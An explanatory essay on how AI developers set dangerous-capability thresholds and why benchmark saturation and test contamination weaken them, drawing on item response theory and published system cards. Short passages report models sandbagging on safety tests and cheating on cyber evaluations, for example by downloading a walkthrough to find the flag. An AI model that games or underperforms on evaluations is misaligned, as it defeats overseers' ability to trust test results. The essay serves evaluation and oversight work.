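# Setting dangerous-capability thresholds for AI that stay meaningful as benchmarks saturate

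## What a capability threshold is and how a test comes to stand for it

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has promised stronger safeguards for a model. The ability might be helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or automating AI research. Developers publish their thresholds in documents with names such as "frontier safety framework" and "responsible scaling policy". They judge whether a model has reached a threshold largely by testing the model.

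A set of questions that distinguished weak models from strong ones two years ago may be useless now, because every new model answers nearly all of them correctly or because the questions have ended up in the training data. The promise tied to the test stays in force even as the test becomes a worse measure of capability. Schools, licensing boards and psychologists have had similar trouble with exams and IQ scales for about a century, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their work.

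### The if-then form

The frameworks share a conditional form. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place before going further, which usually means releasing the model and sometimes means continuing to develop it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. By the time METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a policy, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. Lawmakers have adopted this form too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models,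 signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI has not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level for biological weapons, and it promises to halt further development until it has.

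Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less binding about what must happen once a threshold is reached. It pairs each threshold with one set of safeguards that the company plans to apply whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. The company argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections may set the pace.

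### Three sentences about biological weapons

Nearly every framework covers biological weapons, so their thresholds for these weapons are the easiest to compare. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) has a threshold for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background.

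Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework, from April 2025, sets the High threshold at a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but in September it was still using the existing thresholds to classify its Astra model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

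Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It starts from a path to severe harm and works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to help someone follow it. Some levels are defined by uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. In version 3.0 of the company's framework, the one METR compared in December 2025, a model reached the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that added to expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI.

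These thresholds all describe how much better certain people would do at producing a certain kind of weapon with the model than without it. None of them specifies a test or a score, and words like "significantly" and "meaningful" are open to interpretation. Checking one directly would mean giving the model to some novices, withholding it from others, and waiting to see who produced a weapon. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so developers test something else and use the result to argue whether the model has crossed the threshold.

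### From threat model to safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons (CB-1) is convenient to follow from start to finish because the public record of decisions about it and its predecessor goes back to 2025.

Setting a capability threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. When Anthropic amended its policy in May 2025, it explained that the threat in question came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats the safeguards across the board, than through theft of the model. If the concern is many amateurs asking a model questions, the money should go into filtering its answers, and defending against a few corrupt employees matters less for this danger.

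The threshold sentence turns the threat model into a level of ability. Indicators are the tests and other observations that serve as evidence of whether a model has that ability. In its system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed several, including expert probing for dangerous help, an uplift trial on a virology protocol and another on a catastrophic biology scenario, and automated evaluations, which need few enough resources to repeat on each new model. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who lack it. OpenAI similarly divides its testing between tests that keep up with frequent releases and slower "deeper dives" that check whether the quick tests can be trusted.

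The next step should be to set a pass mark, or cut score, which is the score on an indicator at which the developer treats the threshold as reached. Anthropic's policy has none for biological weapons, and the company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether the threshold has been reached. It had already stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. METR found that xAI and Magic put more weight on quantitative benchmarks than most other developers. Where other developers set pass marks, these apply to particular tests and change when the tests do.

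In a hypothetical case, a developer writes 100 items, each a single question or task, about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. Its advisers estimate that any model able to coach a novice through making a weapon would get at least 60 right, so the developer sets the pass mark at 60. A model scores 35, and the developer concludes that it could not coach the novice.

That conclusion depends on three assumptions. First, troubleshooting must be essential for the novice. Second, the model's score must reflect its full ability, but OpenAI says it is still researching "sandbagging", in which a model performs significantly differently on a safety test than under real conditions. Third, the advisers must be right to set the cutoff at 60. If the developer later switches to a harder set of 100 items, 60 will be the wrong cutoff, even though the model and the wording of the threshold haven't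 changed.

People make the decision that follows a test score. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group.

Anthropic made the decision about known biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It switched on a stronger set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, because improving test results meant it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic science training. Anthropic said it took this step as a precaution. By September 2026 it was firmer, judging in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model did have CB-1 capabilities. It placed the same model below the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but admitted some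 uncertainty. MCNAIR's outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* questioned the basis for the CB-2 judgment, noting that the evaluations Anthropic relied on most may have involved fewer than ten experts.

Anthropic's safeguards plan for this threshold includes classifiers (smaller programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes another safeguard, used when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. Questions on some sensitive topics went to a less capable model instead, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains who can use the versions released in November. The general public gets the model with strong biology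 safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the version of the same model for approved users.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling out a threshold means showing that a model is below it, and ruling it in means showing that the model has reached it. Ruling out a threshold from a low test score requires different premises than ruling it in from a high one, so one good test may not do both.

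Using a test to rule out a capability requires assuming that any model that has reached the threshold will score at least 60. If that assumption holds, a model that scores 35 has not reached the threshold. Ruling the capability in requires the converse, that any model that scores at least 60 has reached the threshold. This is a much stronger claim, and for written tests it is usually doubtful. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and a model may be excellent at answering virology questions without being able to help a novice overcome the lack of any of these.

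A test made of questions is therefore mainly useful while models fail it, because the developer can then argue that they are safe in this respect. Once models pass, the developer can no longer make that argument and has learned little about whether they are dangerous, since a model that only knows the relevant facts would also be expected to pass. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Opus 4. Showing that a model is dangerous requires evidence from closer to the real activity, such as an uplift trial, which takes longer and needs human participants. The developer needs a default in the meantime, and in 2025 Anthropic's was to add the safeguards without waiting for proof.

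### Capability as a proxy for risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability of harm and its severity. A model's capabilities affect both, but so do other factors, so even a perfect test of capability would not be a test of risk.

A made-up example shows how risk can change while a model's capability stays the same. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding alone and a 1 in 1,000 chance with a model's full help. The expected number of successes is 0.01 a year without the model and 0.1 with the model freely available. If safeguards keep 90 of the 100 from getting any useful help, the expected number is 0.019, because ten people have the higher chance of success and ninety have the lower.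 The risk is then about a fifth of what it was without safeguards, although the model is just as capable and would get the same score on every test run with the safeguards off. If twice as many people try, the risk doubles, again with no change in capability.

Both of the other factors have come up in practice. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No capability test would have detected this. The added danger depends on who the contractors were and what they asked for, which such a test doesn't measure either. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using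 Claude AI*. The CB-1 sentence is about people with basic training, but scientists may start with a higher chance of success and may want a different kind of help.

Developers still have a decent reason to rely on the proxy. They can measure what a model does before they release it, but nobody can count would-be attackers, and waiting for harm to show up in the statistics would be too late to prevent it. OpenAI will track a danger under its framework only if it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. Anthropic has gone some way towards assessing risk directly. Since February 2026 it has published Risk Reports, in which it examines the threat model, the capabilities and the safeguards, then estimates the remaining risk. That estimate still relies partly on capability tests, so a saturated test weakens the Risk Report as well.

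### Three ways the chain breaks

The hypothetical test with 100 items and a pass mark of 60 can go wrong for its developer in three ways, which people often confuse with one another.

Saturation, also called a ceiling effect, occurs when test takers score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Even if a model's score of 96 out of 100 is accurate, a far more capable successor can gain only four more points, so the developer cannot tell from the scores how quickly the danger is growing, or whether it is growing at all. Adding harder items would help, provided someone can write them.

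Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to test items or their answers before or during the test, for instance because they were in its training data or because it found them on the web while working. In this case the 96 is inflated, because the model might have scored 55 on questions it had never seen. The developer needs unseen items of the same difficulty rather than harder ones.

The comparison behind a threshold can also move while the test stays sound. A criterion-referenced score measures what the test taker can do, while a norm-referenced score compares the test taker with a reference group, such as human experts or earlier models. Suppose the developer set the pass mark at 60 because practising virologists averaged 60 with a search engine. Two years later, virologists work with AI models and average 85. If the developer measures them again and moves the pass mark to 85, a model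 that scores 70 no longer requires safeguards, though it helps a novice exactly as much as before. OpenAI avoids this in principle by using the tools of 2021 as its reference, but that is harder to do in a trial because participants have to work without tools that most of them now use every day.

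## What happens to a test at its ceiling

When two models both answer every item correctly, they get the same score however far apart their abilities are. A test loses most of its measuring power well before models reach a perfect score. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that place test takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale, lets evaluators calculate how much of that power remains. Psychologists built it for human exams. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and traces the version with two parameters per item to work by Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968.

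### How much a test can still measure

In the two-parameter model, the probability P that a test taker gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The symbol θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, so a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes b. When a is high, models just below b nearly always fail and models just above it nearly always succeed. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.7, raised to the power x. When a is 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e. A model three units above the difficulty therefore has odds of about 20 to 1, and one five units above has odds of about 148 to 1.

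*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to answers from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks. Discrimination (*a*) varied about tenfold between questions within every benchmark, so a simpler model that gave every question the same value fitted worse. Adding a parameter for lucky guesses rarely helped. The benchmarks measured refusals and truthfulness, so the results might differ for tests of dangerous capabilities.

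An evaluator learns most from an item when the result is hard to predict. Watching a model solve something it had a 99% chance of solving reveals almost nothing about how able it is. The formula for an item's information expresses this:

I = a²P(1 − P)

For a = 1, I peaks at 0.25 when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. Information adds across items, so the standard error of the ability estimate, roughly the size of a typical error, is 1/√(sum of I).

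Here is how that works out for a test of 50 items, all with a = 1 and all equally difficult:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance on each item | Expected score | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 47.6 | 2.26 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 49.7 | 0.33 | 1.7 |

The error is six times larger in the last row than in the first, on the same 50 items. Differences in raw scores also shrink near the ceiling. A model one unit above the items' difficulty would average 23 more correct answers than a model one unit below it, but a model five units above would average only two more than a model three units above.

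Adding more items of the same difficulty hardly helps. A developer would need about 1,900 such items to measure the strongest model in the table as precisely as the evenly matched one. Varying the difficulty works much better. If 25 of the 50 items were four units harder, the standard error for the strongest model would fall from 1.7 to 0.44, while the error for the evenly matched model would rise only from 0.28 to 0.39.

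Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports scores that seem to be squeezed together near a test's ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Opus 4.6 scored 91.3%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 91.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 93.2%, a spread of about four questions. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of pattern puzzles where scores were much further from the ceiling, Opus 4.6 scored 68.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 45.1% and GPT-5.2 54.2%. Pattern puzzles test a different skill, so the three models may really be closer in science, but GPQA Diamond left little room for a wide gap to appear.

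### Lower bounds and false ceilings

Suppose a model gets all 50 items right. A model whose ability is 2.8 units above the items' difficulty would do that about one time in twenty, and weaker models would do it less often, so an evaluator can be fairly confident that the true ability is at least 2.8 units above. The result sets no upper limit on ability, because the probability of a perfect score keeps rising towards 1 as ability increases. It is 71% at five units above and almost 100% at ten.

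A single wrong answer nominally restores an upper limit. With 49 out of 50 correct, the same reasoning gives a range from about 2.3 to 6.9 units above the difficulty. That range is very wide, and its top end depends entirely on the one miss being a real failure. If the answer key was wrong, the model deserved a perfect score and there is again no upper limit.

Errors in the answer key can also create a false ceiling. If three of the 50 items have the wrong answer in the key, a model that answers everything correctly scores 47, or 94%, and so does every stronger model after it. A developer unaware of the errors would think there was still room for improvement, and might conclude from several such scores in a row that progress had stalled.

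When most models solve nearly all the sound questions on a test, the faulty ones can decide the ranking, and a strong model loses points for correct answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of maths word problems, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top after revision.

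Models with high total scores should do better on a sound question than models with low ones. To find flawed questions, Truong and colleagues flag those that show the opposite pattern and have an expert check them. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. The method depends on some models getting a question right and others getting it wrong. If every model is strong enough to reject a wrong answer key, they are all marked wrong, and someone has to find the mistake by rereading the question.

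Saturation also degrades the data that evaluators would use to repair a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that when almost every model passes an item, its estimated difficulty tends towards minus infinity, because any sufficiently low value fits the results. They dropped 188 items that had no usable answers or the same result from every model. A developer who wants to put scores from an old test and a harder one on the same scale would therefore do well to start linking the tests while models still fail some of the old items.

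### Why passing leaves the threshold open

A low score on a necessary skill puts an upper bound on what a model can do, and evaluators need such a bound to rule out that the model has crossed a threshold. A score at the test's ceiling gives only a lower bound, and only on the skill tested, so it cannot establish whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic writes this asymmetry into its definitions. Most of its tests are "rule-out" evaluations. If a model passes one, Anthropic concludes only that the evaluation is "no longer useful to rule out the presence of that capability", not that the model is dangerous. Its "rule-in" evaluations set a higher bar and require consistent success, but even a pass on one of those is not conclusive by itself.

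A rule-out test can no longer rule out a capability once a model reaches the pass mark, which can be far below full marks. For example, VCT is a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that combines text and images in its questions. In the version Anthropic uses, a model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. Experts average 22.1%, and Anthropic set its pass mark there. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. If all the questions were equally hard, the test would measure ability best at almost exactly that score. Anthropic could keep using VCT to compare one model with the next, but could no longer use it to argue that a model falls short of an expert. Major developers share the test through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so any of them that adopts the same pass mark will be unable to use VCT as rule-out evidence once its own model reaches that score.

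Anthropic calls a test "saturated" both when scores are near the maximum and when models have merely passed it. If scores are near the maximum, the developer needs harder items. If a model has scored well above the pass mark, harder items alone do not help, and the developer has to justify a higher pass mark or test something closer to the real harm.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic was assessing Opus 4.6 against two thresholds from the version of its policy then in force. CBRN-4 concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. AI R&D-4 meant being able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic judged that the model had crossed neither, but repeated a warning from its previous system card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". The main automated results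 in Anthropic's system card were these:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Pass mark or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | |
| Long-form virology, influenza | 0.79 | Below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in |
| Long-form virology, SARS-CoV | 0.90 | Same |
| VCT | 48.3% | 22.1% (expert average) |
| Short computational biology tasks | Passed 6 of 6 | Lower bounds set with outside partners |
| Creative biology questions | 60.3% | No pass mark; biology PhDs got 14% on a subset |
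| **Cyber** | | |
| Cybench, one attempt | 93% | No pass mark |
| Cybench, 30 attempts | 100% | No pass mark |
| CyberGym, one attempt | 66% | No pass mark |
| **AI research** | | |
| Speeding up low-level code (kernels) | 190×, or 427× with experimental tools | 100× |
| Speeding up language-model training | 34× | 4× |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 21.99 | 12 |
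| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 65.8% | 90% |
| Time-series forecasting, hard version | Error of 5.86 | Error of 5.3 or less |
| Research suite 2 | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | 21.2 of 45 | 22.5 of 45 |

In biology, Anthropic described its automated CBRN-4 benchmarks as "largely saturated" and relied mainly on uplift trials and expert probing. The influenza task, from an older set of tests for the threshold about helping people with basic training, shows that rankings near the top of a test can stop matching judgments of overall ability. Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, but its best score in five attempts was 0.79, compared with 0.845 for Opus 4.5 and 0.89 for Sonnet 4.5. Another test in the older set, which was not yet saturated, asked models to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past the screening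 that DNA suppliers use. Models could do one or the other, but none reliably did both.

Anthropic did not set a pass mark for the creative biology questions because nobody knew which score would correspond to real danger. It expected that a model with a low score would not help with creative weapons work, but it treated the test as a weak signal. Scores had risen from 48.8% for Sonnet 4.5 to 52.4% for Opus 4.5 and then to 60.3%. Anthropic described a "frog-boiling effect", in which a developer that compares each model only with the one before may see only small increases even as they add up to a large one.

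Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold, but Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber evaluations and that the company could no longer use them to track progress. This is clearly right for Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges of which Anthropic ran 37. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 60% for Sonnet 4.5 to 79% for Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6.

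Allowing 30 attempts per task makes models reach the ceiling even sooner. If a model has probability p of solving a task on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 30 tries, a task that the model solves one time in ten has a 96% chance of counting as solved. This is a sensible way to score a rule-out test, since a real attacker can keep trying, but a developer who also wants to see the next model's improvement should keep the single-attempt scores.

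CyberGym is harder to call saturated, because Opus 4.6 failed a third of the tasks and the test had no pass mark. Anthropic's better argument was that its own testers had seen abilities that none of these evaluations captured, including some it had expected only later. Across five categories of hacking challenge (which overlap with Cybench), Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49. It solved all five of the network challenges, which Anthropic treats as key indicators of catastrophic risk. But a model with only a 55% chance on each would still solve all five about one time in twenty, so even the lower bound that a perfect score places on the model's success rate is loose.

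The AI research tests show the other meaning of saturation most clearly, because a speed-up has no maximum. A model that makes training 34 times faster could still be outdone by one that makes it 50 times faster. But Anthropic could no longer say that its model fell short of an expert, whose reference solution made training four times faster. The kernels result also depended heavily on the software around the model. An experimental set of tools raised the best speed-up from 190× to 427×. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300×.

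On research suite 2, Anthropic set the threshold at 0.6, low enough to be confident that any score below it ruled out AI R&D-4. Opus 4.5 had already passed it with 0.604, and the newer model scored 0.612. We can infer little from that increase about how much closer the newer model was to replacing a researcher.

Opus 4.6 still fell below the pass mark on some tests, including the 45 harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It narrowly failed this subset, which was meant as a checkpoint on the way to AI R&D-4, but passed most of the tests designed for that higher threshold. Opus 4.5 had scored about the same on the subset. Faulty problems or a real weakness shared by both models could explain the plateau. Someone would have to go through the failures one by one to find out.

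With most of these tests at their ceiling, Anthropic based its AI R&D judgment primarily on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### After February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month rated the risk from automated research as very low, and said the company hoped to develop new ways of assessing it, "especially as current methods saturate". By August, Anthropic was assessing Model 2, an unreleased system that it considered somewhat more capable than its predecessor. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the new Risk Report as saying that the company was less confident than before, because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

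At about the same time, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. A developer can also be unable to rule out a capability when no test is at its ceiling, for instance if the results conflict, but the effect on the release is the same.

Anthropic's August report included one test, CoBench, on which models could still score higher. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes the test, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic removed the tasks that Claude Mythos Preview already did reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully stand in for its research staff would score about 85%.

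Removing the easy tasks keeps these scores near the middle of the range, where a test measures best. It also makes the 62.8% understate how often Model 2 could diagnose all such problems, because the score excludes those that were easy for an earlier model.

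## How leaked test items distort a threshold

Even a test that is far from saturated gives the wrong score if the model has already seen some of the items. Suppose a model can solve 35 in 100 questions it has never seen, and has memorised the answers to a share c of the test. Its expected score is c + (1 − c) × 0.35. If 39 of the 100 items in the hypothetical virology test leak, the model's expected score reaches the pass mark of 60. A model that can solve 55 in 100 unseen questions needs only 12 leaked items to reach it, so small leaks matter most for the models closest to the threshold.

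### How items reach a model

Large models train on much of the public web, which includes many test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) checked popular benchmarks against DCLM-baseline, a large corpus of web text, and classed 27.7% of MMLU (a general-knowledge exam) and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge (science questions) as contaminated. Cyber tests are especially exposed because, as *MiST* (2026) notes, they often draw on the same public material that developers use to train security models. For example, competitors have posted walkthroughs of many of the hacking challenges in Cybench.

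Test items can leak as exact copies, but *Excess Separability* (2026) also counts paraphrases, online discussions of a benchmark, and the source document behind a question as leaks. Source documents are a difficult case for a biology test, because a model trained on the virology paper behind a question has also learned some virology.

Near-copies of test items are common in training data, and the usual filters miss most of them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3, using a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages. They looked for examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words or code. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set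 of competition problems. Other developers' published filters each removed at most 6.5% of these near-copies.

They then trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half for which the model had seen no near-copies. Accuracy on a related test of detective stories stayed at about 28%. This pattern fits training to a test's format, where the model gets better at one kind of item without getting much better at the skill behind it. The evidence that the skill didn't improve much is weak, though, because 28% is close to guessing and the detective test might have missed a real improvement. Training on near-copies of MBPP, a coding test, raised the score on a different coding test from 55% to 67%, so some of what models learn this way is useful.

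A more realistic experiment used four near-copies of each chosen item per 10,000 training examples, roughly the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP in Olmo's data. Three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained without near-copies. For Olmo, part of that gap came from a decline in the model trained without near-copies.

A model with web access can also find answers during the test, even when the items are newer than the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this "solution contamination". Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's past test logs and found that at least 0.3% of Cybench runs succeeded this way. Three of these successes were by GPT-5 and one was by o3. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough and searched it for the flag, the secret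 string that proves a challenge is solved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen models try the same thing in its cyber tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, its staff read transcripts by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated the results they publish.

Leaks are much larger when the questions circulate widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, 2026) tracked the searches of Tongyi DeepResearch, a web-browsing agent, on six medical tests. On MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated the score by up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. That is probably too high, because the agent found explicit answers to only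 3 of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most. The 4% seems to come from comparing the overall score, 24.8%, with the 20.8% on questions where no search result pointed to a benchmark site, and those questions may have been harder.

A large leak can also leave the score almost unchanged. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 items from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

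### Checking for leaks

The direct way to check for leaked test items is to search the training data, but *Test of Time* (2025) points out that most developers of frontier models do not release theirs. So outsiders have to infer leaks from a model's answers.

One way to detect leaked items is to write a new parallel test and see whether the model's score drops. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured how well this works on small models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded ones, then subtracted the same gap for a clean model. Models trained on the original test items showed an average gap of 18.7 percentage points, while models trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed none.

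Rewording test questions failed to reveal a leak when the leaked questions were themselves paraphrases. Models trained on the reworded questions did slightly better on those than on the originals, so they looked clean. Their scores were 33 points lower on newly written questions, which revealed the leak. A clean model was also essential for comparison, because rewording lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. An evaluator of a frontier model may have no clean model of similar strength to compare it with. If a developer has trained a model on the test's format, the model's scores on new questions in that format will also be too high.

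An easier check is to remove whatever the model needs to solve the task honestly. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this in *Beyond Success Rate* with BOTS v1, a public cyber-defence exercise. In it, a model searches a simulated company's records to reconstruct an attack. They ran the 31 questions normally, then again with no tools or records. The last column below estimates how well each model did on the points it could not get from the question alone. It reverses the formula above to give (score − c) / (1 − c).

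| Model | With tools and records | Question only | Estimate for the remaining points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% | 58% |

GPT-5.5's score falls from 81% to 58%, while Fable 5's hardly changes. The estimate is rough because each model took the question-only version once, and the questions it could not recall may be the harder ones. Kassianik and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with contamination but does not prove how it happened. Easy questions would not by themselves explain why some strong models got half the points from the question alone while others got about a seventh.

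Test writers can also put a "canary" in the test file, a string that appears nowhere else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the standard methods. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on the file. If it can't, that proves little, because the model may have seen the file without memorising the string, and people who repost a question rarely copy the canary. A related statistical test checks whether a model assigns the items a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. It has a similar weakness, since it detects the file as a whole and misses items that leaked one at a time.

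Comparing a model's scores on items published before and after its training cutoff needs no cooperation from the developer, but it does need enough recent items. *CyberGym* (2025) made this comparison on 1,507 software vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the 1,365 from before its cutoff and 5.6% of the 142 from after. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate did not drop (11.9% before, 12.5% after). None of the differences was statistically significant, and *CyberGym* concludes that contamination had no strong effect. But the 95% interval for GPT-4.1's difference is about zero to eight percentage points, so a substantial leak remains possible. Older and newer items may also differ in difficulty.

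A benchmark may contain almost no items newer than a very recent model. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which models write programs that look for security flaws in code, has 300 tasks, and only three have official vulnerability records that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. *CheckerBench* therefore also tests models on 100 tasks with the telltale names in the code disguised. Disguising the names reduced how often Opus 4.8 could identify the exact vulnerability from 10% to 1% of cases, but its success rate on the tasks fell by only three percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a similar pattern. Recognising a flaw did not seem to help the models much in writing a program to detect it.

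### Improbable patterns of answers

Exam boards have another tool, which needs only one set of answers. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) describes person-fit statistics as one of five statistical approaches to detecting fraud in educational tests. They measure how improbable a test taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given the item difficulties that an IRT model has estimated. The best-known is

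l_z = (L − E(L)) / SD(L)

L is the logarithm of the probability of the test taker's actual pattern of right and wrong answers. E(L) and SD(L) are its mean and standard deviation for test takers of the same ability. A strongly negative value of (L − E(L)) / SD(L) means that the test taker failed too many easy items and solved too many hard ones.

For example, a model might score 20 on a test with 20 easy and 20 hard items. If a model of that ability has an 88% chance of solving each easy item and a 12% chance of solving each hard one, it should get about 18 easy items and 2 hard ones right. It should produce about 5 surprises on average, meaning easy items failed or hard items solved, with a standard deviation of about 2. If it instead gets 14 easy and 6 hard items right, it has produced 12 surprises, about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, which gives an l_z of −3.5. A weaker model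 that had seen the answers to a few hard items would produce this pattern, even though its total score looks ordinary.

Checking for unexpected correct answers fails to reveal a leak if every item leaked, because the model solves nearly everything and looks very capable. It also fails if most of the models used to estimate the items' difficulty had seen the same items, because those items then look easy and solving them is not unexpected.

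Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l_z on a related problem. They told models to be extremely cautious during a test of refusals, which distorted the models' answers. When the distortion affected only part of the test, l_z flagged at least 80% of the runs under every wording of the instruction. When it affected the whole test, l_z flagged 35%. Both figures are for a false-alarm rate of 10%. They don't measure how often l_z detects leaks, but a leak of the whole test would probably be hard to catch for the same reason.

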